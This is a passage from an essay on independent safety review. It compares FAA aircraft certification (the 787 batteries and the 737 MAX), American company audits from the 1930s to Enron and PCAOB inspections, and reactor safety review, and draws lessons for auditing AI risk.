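Boeing applied for approval of its 787 in 2003 and told the FAA the next year that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The existing battery rules dated from the 1960s and 1970s and covered older types. The FAA knew that phone and electric-vehicle makers had had trouble with lithium-ion cells, which can catch fire and are prone to thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature.

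The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for the batteries. Most described a result or a piece of equipment and gave no number. Under the second, for example, the design had to preclude "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

The American pilots' union commented on four of the nine. Among other things, it wanted a guarantee that the crew would have a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA answered that its requirements were meant to prevent such fires, and changed nothing in response to any of the comments.

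When the FAA met a technology without adequate standards, it wrote some and went ahead with the review. This is routine, and the FAA also set special conditions for the 787 on 13 other subjects. According to the argument in the first section, review cannot work when criteria are missing, but the FAA writes the missing criteria as part of the review. The 787 battery also shows how a review can go wrong after the criteria are written.

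### The 787 battery

Boeing hired the French company Thales to design part of the 787's electrical system, and Thales hired the Japanese company GS Yuasa to make the batteries. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reconstructs what the three companies and the FAA did. Its publisher, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft.

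Boeing classed a battery that released smoke and fire as catastrophic, and one that released smoke or gas without fire as hazardous. The limits were therefore 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, respectively. Boeing's analysis identified overcharging as the only way a battery could catch fire, so the company added protections against it. Boeing recognised that a short circuit inside a cell could make it vent gas or liquid through its safety valve, but assumed that the damage would stop at that cell.

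Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The figure came from GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and had seen none of them fail. That record gives the prediction some support. A 787 battery has eight cells, so by the rule of three, supporting the prediction requires about 240 million cell-hours without a failure. The industrial cells would have reached that total after two years.

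The bigger problem was whether the comparison was valid. The arithmetic may have been sound for the industrial cells, but cells in an aircraft go through changes of altitude, for example, that industrial cells don't. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two groups' uses or operating conditions.

Boeing had even less evidence for its belief that a failure would not spread. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a prototype battery. The cell smoked and the neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent. GS Yuasa did not run this test at the battery's maximum operating temperature. The prototype also differed from the final design and was not electrically grounded, whereas a battery in an aircraft would be. Japanese investigators later ran three nail tests on 787 batteries, two of them with the battery grounded, and the failure spread in both of those.

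Two earlier battery failures had been warnings, and the FAA knew about both. A battery caught fire at a supplier's building in the same month as the nail test, and another vented during testing in 2009. The manufacturers redesigned the battery after each failure, mainly to improve its charging protections. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit in both cases.

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. One cell had short-circuited, and the failure had spread through the battery. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours.

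At the predicted rate, the expected number of such events in that time was 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 0.005. The chance of two or more would have been roughly 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction, although two events are too few to estimate it precisely. About fifteen months of airline service were enough to refute the prediction, which would have taken 30 million flight hours to confirm.

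The NTSB found that Boeing staff acting for the FAA and the FAA's own engineers had reviewed the safety assessment several times without noticing its weaknesses. They had both a numerical limit and a special condition that explicitly prohibited thermal runaway. However, none of the certification documents linked each special condition to the assumptions behind it and the tests meant to satisfy it. Nobody required a test of the finished battery with one cell in thermal runaway.

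It might have been enough to ask the company how it knew that a failure in one cell wouldn't spread. The NTSB concluded that the FAA needed outside technical knowledge. It recommended that the FAA set up a panel of independent experts early in the certification of new technologies, and did not ask for a stricter numerical target.

The FAA's own follow-up was more favourable. In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing reported that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and fix problems. Eight months later the NTSB blamed the Boston fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and on the FAA's failure to notice. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the joint team looked at the whole aircraft and the NTSB at one battery, but the joint team was judging its own organisations' processes.

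### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an update of the older 737, was also subject to a numerical standard and a formal review. It entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators suspected that a flight-control function called MCAS had pushed each plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was about to stall, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

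Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition, two levels below catastrophic. The permitted rate was therefore 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one, and the rule that no single failure may have catastrophic results did not apply. Under that classification, the function was allowed to depend on one sensor.

That classification assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB found that the pilots in the two crashes had not responded as the hazard assessment assumed, and that the FAA's guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for several alarms going off at once. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said "we have found a gap" between those assumptions and what happened (AINonline, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737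 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

A reviewer who only checked the failure rate against the limit would have missed this. The mistake was in deciding which limit applied.

The review was only partly independent, because the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out certification work on its behalf. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), found that the FAA's limited involvement and poor awareness of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's plans properly. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees the FAA had authorized to approve design changes.

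JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) said that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety", because complex systems can interact in ways that no rule anticipates. MCAS began as a fairly mild function for certain high-speed turns. Boeing then extended it to low speeds, and it became much more aggressive. The panel asked whether poor communication had kept people from considering the consequences of the change. It also credited certification with a major role in an exemplary safety record of about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide.

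In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the FAA's control over company employees who certify on its behalf. It also required the FAA to make manufacturers document certain technical details, ways a system could fail, and how long pilots would take to respond. The FAA added this requirement to its revised guidance in 2024 and left the one-in-a-billion limit unchanged. The reforms focused on independence and hidden assumptions because those had failed.

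### Did the reviewers add real scrutiny?

Certification changes what manufacturers do. Boeing built overcharge protection into the 787's batteries partly because the FAA required it, and the rule against single failures affects the design of every airliner. After the fires, Boeing put the batteries in steel enclosures that vent smoke outside the aircraft, and the FAA made the change mandatory. This went further than the original special conditions required.

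The FAA can also stop aircraft from flying. An airliner cannot enter service without its certificate, and the FAA grounded the American 787s on the day of the second battery failure. It was slower with the MAX, which China and the European Union grounded first. It did not need to prove in either case that a failure rate had exceeded a numerical limit, because two burning batteries or two similar crashes were reason enough. Before an accident, the FAA can probably refuse approval more easily if the manufacturer has already accepted a numerical limit, as in banking.

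Outsiders can learn more about aircraft certification than about bank supervision. The FAA publishes its special conditions and its replies to comments, so anyone can see what it demanded and which objections it rejected. The detailed safety assessments are not public. In 2007, passengers could read that the 787's batteries must not overheat uncontrollably, but not that the evidence for this included a test in which one nail was driven into one prototype battery.

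The reviewers did worst at finding what insiders had missed. With both the 787 and the MAX, they had the numerical limits that AI safety lacks, but they accepted a false assumption that the calculation depended on. As with the banks, we can't infer from two famous failures how often review fails. But the NTSB and the international panel, which did find the flaws, were more independent than the original reviewers and had good access to the documents. They also had the advantage of knowing where to look.

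## Company audits: independent auditors came before accounting standards

American company audits are a good test of whether standards have to come first, because Congress called for independent auditors when accountants still agreed on very little. Under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, companies that offered securities to the public or listed them on a national exchange had to file financial statements, and an independent accountant had to certify most of them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards today, was founded in 1973.

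### Forty years from auditors to a standards board

Accountants had some earlier work to build on. After the 1929 crash, a committee of the American Institute of Accountants, the national professional body, exchanged letters with the New York Stock Exchange about improving company reports. The letters, which the institute published in 1934, contained five accounting principles and a recommendation that auditors state whether a company's accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting". In *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967), Carman Blough, a former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called the letters the first milestone. Congress created the SEC in 1934 to administer the securities laws of 1933 and 1934.

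Five principles left most accounting questions unsettled. In the first half of 1935, more than 2,500 listed companies filed statements with the SEC, and anyone could buy copies for ten cents a page. Analysts and bankers could now compare the companies' accounting methods, and they found large differences.

In *Some Accounting Problems of the Securities and Exchange Commission*, a speech to New York accountants, Blough (1937) said that the country's accountants seemed to agree on very few principles beyond the simple rules of double-entry bookkeeping. He knew of no satisfactory definition of "generally accepted accounting principles", although the profession and the SEC both used the phrase. He also doubted that widely used methods were always sound. An accountant might give in to a valued client on a point that seemed too small to resign over. After a few reputable firms had done the same,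 a textbook writer would describe the practice, and other accountants would cite the textbook.

The SEC could have written the rules itself, but Blough thought many of them would have been premature or unsound. Instead, SEC staff asked whether the methods in each filing were generally recognised. If a company counted government bonds as cash, the SEC would make it amend its accounts. If a company listed its own repurchased shares as an asset, Blough might think this wrong but still accept it with a clear disclosure, because many respectable accountants did the same. According to the SEC Historical Society, the commissioners repeatedly voted three to two to accept disclosure in place of correction.

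In April 1938 the SEC announced a test based on "substantial authoritative support":

- If a company's method had no such support, the SEC would presume that the accounts were misleading, even if a footnote explained the method.
- If the method had support and the SEC disagreed with it, a footnote was enough, provided the SEC had not already published its view.
- If the SEC had published a contrary view, the company had to correct the accounts.

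The test gave accountants a reason to write accounting rules, though it contained none itself, because the SEC could treat the profession's recommendations as authoritative support. Blough had warned the institute in 1937 that the SEC would act if the profession didn't. In the autumn of 1938 the institute set up a new Committee on Accounting Procedure with 21 members. The members thought a comprehensive statement of principles might take five years, so they started with the most pressing disputes. In 1951 the SEC's chief accountant, King (1951), was still asking where anyone could find a comprehensive and authoritative statement of the principles that auditors cited in every report. A board replaced the committee in 1959, and the FASB later replaced that board.

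### What the early auditors judged against

The 1933 Act gave auditors a standard of care instead of detailed rules. Investors could sue an accountant who had certified a false or misleading statement. The accountant could defend himself by showing that he had made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. "Reasonable" meant what a prudent man would do in managing his own property. The burden of proof was therefore on the accountant, much as it is on a bank with too many exceptions in the Basel backtest, but the Act set no numerical limit.

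Blough's successor, Werntz (1939), acknowledged in *What Is Expected of the Independent Auditor* that the SEC had done little to prescribe what an audit should include. The SEC relied on the profession's usual procedures and the threat of legal penalties. An auditor in the mid-1930s therefore worked from a few written principles and the habits of other accountants, knowing he might have to defend his work in court.

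The evidence on how well this worked is thin. Barton and Waymire (2004), in *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, studied 540 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1929, before either law existed. They concluded that the share prices of companies with better financial reporting fell substantially less in the crash. Leftwich (2004), in a discussion of their paper, questioned that conclusion. Better-run companies might both report more carefully and hold their value better. The study also covers reporting as a whole, so it can't isolate what the auditors contributed.

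In one case in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), a collection of its accounting opinions, auditors found things that managers had missed. A company's records for 1938 were so poor that the auditors had to reconstruct much of them. They found unrecorded payments from customers, which had gone to an affiliated company, an officer or the main supplier. They also reduced a debt to the affiliate from $54,000 to $39,000. The officer responsible for both companies' accounts apparently hadn't known about the transaction behind most of the difference. The SEC's chief accountant considered the auditors' certificate misleading because it implied that this had been an ordinary audit of ordinary records.

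Two large frauds show how much an auditor could miss. At Interstate Hosiery Mills, a stocking manufacturer, an employee of the outside auditors inflated the company's assets by $1.9 million, or about 40%, between 1934 and 1937 (Heier and Leach-López, 2010, *Development of Modern Auditing Standards*). The SEC believed that his firm would have exposed him if it had properly reviewed his work.

The second fraud was at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose president was a convicted swindler living under a false name. Price Waterhouse certified its 1937 accounts, which showed more than $87 million of assets. About $19 million of this was fictitious, nearly all of it inventory that did not exist and debts that no customer owed. The auditors had seen documents supporting the invented sales. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), these included a contract with a sales agency,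 a guarantee from the agency's parent company and a credit report on the guarantor.

At the time, auditors did not routinely watch a client count its stock or write to its customers to confirm what they owed. In October 1939, the American Institute of Accountants issued the first of its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), which made both steps generally accepted procedure wherever they were practicable and reasonable. The institute insisted that existing procedures had been sufficient with very few exceptions, and that an auditor was not an "insurer or guarantor". In 1941, the SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that now appears in Illinois's law on AI audits. The profession did not formally adopt such standards until 1948.

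American auditors worked for years without settled criteria, and their work helped to produce them. Disagreements among accountants showed up in the filings, and frauds exposed missing checks. This is evidence against the claim that review has to wait for agreed standards. It is weaker evidence that the early audits protected investors, since a firm rule requiring auditors to visit warehouses might well have exposed the McKesson fraud sooner.

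### Materiality without a number

Even with today's detailed standards, auditors have to decide which errors matter. An error counts as material if it would probably influence the judgement of a reasonable person who relies on the accounts. Many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% was immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepted this as a first step, but warned that exclusive reliance on any numerical threshold "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a formal rule.

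If analysts expect a company to earn 52 cents a share and it earns 50, an overstatement of two cents is only 4%, but it hides that the company missed the forecast. The staff said a small error might also be material if, for example, it turned a loss into a profit, raised managers' bonuses or concealed an illegal transaction. They also worried that managers would deliberately misstate earnings by just under the threshold.

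The FASB had already declined to write a general formula for materiality, reasoning that none could capture everything that goes into an experienced person's judgement. It had seen one study in which auditors differed in their judgements of materiality, and another suggesting that many used a rule of thumb of 5% to 10% of net income.

Judgement can also favour the company. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, examined correspondence between companies and SEC staff. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers considered an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. Some of those managers may have been right. But auditors use materiality in every audit, and it is not a settled criterion, because different reviewers would not apply it alike.

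### Enron and the 3% rule

The energy company Enron used a numerical accounting rule to make its debts look smaller. It did business with special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a limited task. Under 1990s accounting practice, Enron could leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and kept an investment worth at least 3% of the entity's assets at risk throughout.

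Suppose an entity has $100 million of assets. If it borrows $97 million with Enron's guarantee and an independent owner puts in $3 million, Enron can leave the $97 million off its balance sheet. If the owner puts in only $2.9 million, Enron has to include all the entity's debt. Enron bears nearly all the risk in both cases.

Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, explain how Enron applied the rule to a partnership called Chewco. They were a committee of Enron's own board, and one of them had been a director during the events. In 1997 Chewco needed about $383 million to buy a pension fund's share in a joint venture with Enron. The money came from three sources:

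| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bank loan that Enron guaranteed | $240 million |
| Advance from the joint venture itself | $132 million |
| "Equity" from Chewco's partners | $11.5 million |

The equity was 3% of the total, exactly the minimum. But Enron had found no outside investor. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who managed Chewco, put in about $125,000 together with a friend. The other $11.4 million came from Barclays Bank, under documents that let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which protected that much of its money from loss. At most $4.9 million of the equity, or about 1.3% of the total, could count toward the minimum.

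Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, accepted in 2001 that Chewco had failed the test. Correcting the accounts for Chewco and the joint venture added $711 million to Enron's reported debt for 1997 and cut that year's profit from $105 million to $77 million. Enron corrected later years too, and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

SEC staff had regarded 3% as a minimum and thought the right amount depended on the facts, but Enron treated it as a target. The figure helped shield Enron from scrutiny because people focused on the size of the outside investment instead of who would bear the losses. Yet Chewco had not met the 3% requirement, and once the accountants looked closely, the error was hard to defend because the requirement was a specific number.

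The Raptors, a later group of entities, are a better example of following a rule's form while defeating its purpose. They supposedly protected Enron against falls in the value of its investments, but they held mainly Enron's own stock or rights to it. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer supplied the outside equity. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings. Andersen approved the arrangements, but the accounting advisers to Powers and colleagues considered them improper.

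Andersen's independence was also doubtful. On top of its audit fees, it billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the chief financial officer's partnerships, so it audited transactions it had helped to structure. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had made an error of professional judgement about one smaller entity but had not received critical information about Chewco, according to Oil and Gas Investor's *Enron's SPEs, Andersen, SEC and FASB*. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether this was true, because Andersen refused to let them interview its staff. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the failure to blame on the rule and how much on the auditor's ties to its client.

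### What the inspectors measure

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. In August 2026 it published the results of its 2025 inspections. The combined rate for the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, had dropped sharply:

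| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four deficiency rate | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The 2025 deficiency rates were 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rates at the next two firms were much higher, at 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. For audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB covers separately, the 2025 rate was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

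A deficient audit does not mean the company's accounts were wrong, because an auditor can sign correct accounts without having done enough work to know they are correct. The PCAOB also chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the 8% is not an estimate for all Big Four audits.

A falling rate also doesn't prove that audits have improved. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have done better work, the inspectors may have chosen easier audits, or someone may have become more lenient. Kramer suspects leniency. The SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and some may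 have done so, since the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart.

He admits that this is speculation. Disciplinary actions also fell, from 51 to 37 in 2025, and financial penalties fell by half, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). That fits his suspicion, but better audits would also lead to fewer cases. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, attributes the lower rates to meaningful progress by the firms but cautions that inspections are not a comprehensive assessment.

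### Why auditing accounts is easier than auditing AI risk

An auditor can compare a company's accounts with evidence outside them. Werntz wanted auditors to test the records against physical facts and against information from unaffiliated people who did business with the company. After McKesson, the profession could add a useful check because auditors could visit the warehouses and write to the customers. An AI auditor can similarly check some claims, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described. But the auditor has nothing comparable to count when the claim is that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe.

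False accounts also tend to be discovered, because a company can't pay its bills with assets that don't exist. The truth about Chewco took four years to emerge, and some frauds are presumably never discovered, but the profession has still had many failures to learn from. By contrast, an AI developer could badly underestimate a small chance of disaster and see nothing go wrong for years, just as an airliner with a hidden defect can fly safely for a long time.

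The third advantage is liability. Blough recalled that fear of the 1933 Act's penalties, together with a weak market, kept most companies from offering new securities in the first year. In 2002, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it lost its clients. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then the firm could not be saved.

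Legislators could make AI auditors liable too, but investors who sue an accountant can usually put a dollar figure on their losses, and a court can compare the accountant's work with what others in the profession do. AI auditors have little customary practice for a court to compare their work with, and no audit firm could pay for a catastrophe. Liability may also make auditors favour rigid rules, because they can easily defend themselves by showing they followed one.

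### The auditors' record on the four tests

Auditors sometimes find what insiders missed, as they did in the muddled accounts of 1938, but they have been poor at catching determined fraud by senior managers. Better standards helped with fictitious stock but did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's Raptors.

In the 1930s auditors had limited power to change a company's conduct. If they disliked a method that other firms accepted, they could often get no more than a footnote. The 1939 procedures went further, and the institute expected some clients to change how they kept records so that auditors could check the inventory.

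Settled criteria probably help most when an auditor needs to refuse. A company that needs a certified statement can't easily ignore an auditor who won't sign, and in 1939 the institute told accountants to withhold an opinion if their objections were serious enough to negate it. But Blough's description of accountants giving in to clients suggests that refusing was hard when the client could point to a reputable firm that had allowed the same thing. The 1938 test made refusing easier because accounts that used an unsupported method were now presumed misleading. Banking and aviation also support this narrower claim about standards.

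The early system did best at informing outsiders. Investors could see companies' accounting methods years before the profession agreed on which methods were right, and Blough attributed much of the push for common principles to the resulting criticism. Outsiders learned less about the audits. From 1935 the SEC required auditors to describe the scope of their work in their certificates, but Werntz reported in 1939 that the requirement had not produced the information the SEC expected. The PCAOB now publishes its findings about individual firms, but the law keeps the firms' objections to draft findings confidential, so the public can't tell whether drafts of the 2025 reports listed more deficiencies.

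## Reactor safety review before numerical goals

Nuclear power is a harder test than accounting, because a bad accident could kill thousands of people and early reviewers had little experience to draw on. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is an expert panel that advises the American government on reactor safety. It and its predecessors reviewed reactors for almost four decades before the government adopted numerical goals for the risk to the public.

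According to *ACRS History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) regulatory work in 1975, the AEC set up its first reactor safety panel in 1947 and merged it with a second in 1953 to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). The AEC had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it, and the committee could only advise.

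### What the committee judged against

The law required "adequate protection" of public health and safety but didn't define it. In March 1956 the AEC told Congress that safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, reducing the probability of such accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and using containment and isolation to protect people if one happened anyway. It did not say how low that minimum was. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) explains that regulators did not directly address how safe was safe enough, or quantify the risk they were accepting.

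Reviewers worked with the maximum credible accident, the worst one they found believable. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a break in the largest cooling pipe. They made pessimistic assumptions and asked whether the containment building would hold and how much radiation would reach people outside. The AEC's 1962 siting rules used reference doses of 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The reviewers therefore had some numbers, but these applied to the consequences of an accident they had chosen by judgement.

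Distance was another safeguard. A 1950 rule of thumb set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor without containment:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

A reactor producing 200,000 kilowatts of heat needed a safety distance of about 4.5 miles. One producing 3 million kilowatts, typical of later plants, would have needed 17 miles, which was impractical for companies that wanted to build near their customers. Containment therefore increasingly replaced distance.

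The committee also wanted layers of protection, so that one failure would not leave the public exposed. In a letter about a test reactor, its chairman, McCullough (1958), wrote that operators could bypass a protective instrument while the reactor was running only if that instrument had a duplicate, a condition that made sense even if nobody knew the instrument's failure rate.

A numerical limit would have been hard to apply anyway. For an AEC study published in 1957, researchers asked experts how likely a reactor was to release large amounts of radioactive material outside its containment. Some thought this was impossible to calculate, and the others' estimates ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1997). If the limit had been one in a million, the highest estimate would have been ten times over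 it and the lowest a thousand times under it. The worst accident the researchers modelled would kill up to 3,400 people.

### The Fermi 1 letter

In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie. The site was about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The reactor was to be a fast breeder, a type cooled by liquid sodium and designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used.

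The previous November, a small experimental breeder reactor called EBR-I had partly melted during a test. Reactors are safer if the chain reaction slows down as they heat up, but under some conditions EBR-I's had sped up, and researchers had not clearly established why.

On June 6 the committee sent the AEC a unanimous letter. It said there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could operate at the site without danger to the public. It also said it was impossible to tell whether experiments would provide that assurance by the companies' deadline. The committee asked for specific work:

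- tests of a redesigned EBR-I core, to find out what had made it unstable
- experiments on how the new reactor would respond to small disturbances
- studies of whether melted fuel could fall together and restart the chain reaction, and whether the containment would survive
- more emphasis on EBR-II, a planned experimental reactor much closer to the Fermi design

The members' degree of doubt varied. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his confidence in the experimental programme at about 95%, but said some members' was as low as 50%. He thought the committee should assess the hazard conservatively and leave the commissioners to decide "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept". This let members with different tolerances for risk sign the same letter, because they agreed that the evidence was insufficient.

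The AEC did not publish the letter. On June 28 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for research money.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then demanded the full text. The AEC sent it but asked the Joint Committee to keep it confidential, and the Joint Committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Its officials argued that publication would threaten their advisers' independence, and that one letter from a long discussion could mislead people. They had a point, since experts may write more blandly if they expect newspapers to quote them. But people living near the site had no other way to learn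 what the experts thought.

On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray opposed, to let the companies build the reactor but not operate it until they had solved the safety problems. The AEC seems to have partly followed its experts' advice. Mazuzan and Walker quote a report in which the committee's chairman told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to a research programme. In July the companies had also amended their application to include many of the tests the committee wanted. Murray had already revealed the letter's conclusions by then, so we can't tell how much the companies would have conceded if the letter had stayed secret.

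### Publication by law

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. In 1957 Congress made the advisory committee permanent by law, made its reports public, and required a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC had opposed publication and compulsory hearings. By November the committee was reporting on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, under the amended law.

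Congress gave the committee neither a veto nor a numerical standard. But the AEC could no longer overrule an unfavourable report in secret, and opponents could quote the report at the hearing. Publishing the reports probably did more for the committee's influence than a risk limit would have, given how widely the experts' estimates varied.

Three trade unions had meanwhile challenged the Fermi permit. In June 1960 an appeals court ruled for them by two to one and ordered construction to stop, though the order never took effect. A year later the Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven to two. It held that the AEC could wait until it licensed the reactor to operate before making a definitive finding on safety. The Court did not consider whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected that once a company had spent millions on construction, "the momentum is on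 the side of the applicant".

In October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that data gathered since 1956 had removed its reservations. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) cited experience with fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union and with two new cores in EBR-I, but did not mention any operating experience with EBR-II. The committee cleared the reactor to run at one megawatt of heat, 0.5% of the planned 200 megawatts, and expected more information before it ran at full power.

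On October 5, 1966, a loose metal plate that designers had added as an extra safety measure blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The accident better fits another of Brooks's warnings, that new technologies always bring surprises, many of them in apparently trivial details. He gave this as the main reason to build a prototype first. The accident doesn't show that the 1956 letter was right about the chain reaction, since the cause was different.

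### Emergency cooling

The committee also influenced ordinary water-cooled reactors. By the mid-1960s, companies were planning much larger ones. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt and break through the containment. This was a problem for the approach of choosing a maximum credible accident and relying on the containment to hold.

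In 1966, while reviewing Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York, the committee pressed for better emergency core cooling systems, which put water into the reactor after a pipe breaks, and for more to be done to prevent such breaks. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, and the AEC set up a task force on core melting. The committee relied on a physical argument that the existing protection might not be enough, without an agreed probability of a meltdown to cite.

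That did not prove the new systems would work. Work on a test reactor in Idaho raised further doubts, which led to hearings in 1972 and 1973 that the NRC calls controversial. At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted detailed criteria, including a 2,200°F limit on the temperature of the metal around the fuel. Reviewers could now compare a calculated temperature with a fixed limit, seven years after the committee had pushed for changes.

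### The first risk estimate

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, to estimate the overall risk of a reactor accident. His team used fault trees, as aircraft engineers do. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an AEC adviser found the method persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

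Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) delivered their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had commended the method. It had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the estimates were too optimistic by a factor of four at most, and probably too pessimistic.

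In January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading the situation. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk. The study's calculations were useful for finding neglected kinds of accident, even though nobody could rely on the total.

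### The 0.1% rule

The committee recommended in May 1979 that the NRC consider numerical safety goals, and drafted the first set in 1980. It described choosing the limits as a mainly social and political task. The NRC held two workshops, published a proposal and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting the final goals in 1986.

The NRC's main goals are qualitative. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives help the NRC judge whether plants meet these goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes.

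Using rounded figures that match the limits in current NRC guidance, the rule works out as follows:

| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk per person per year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
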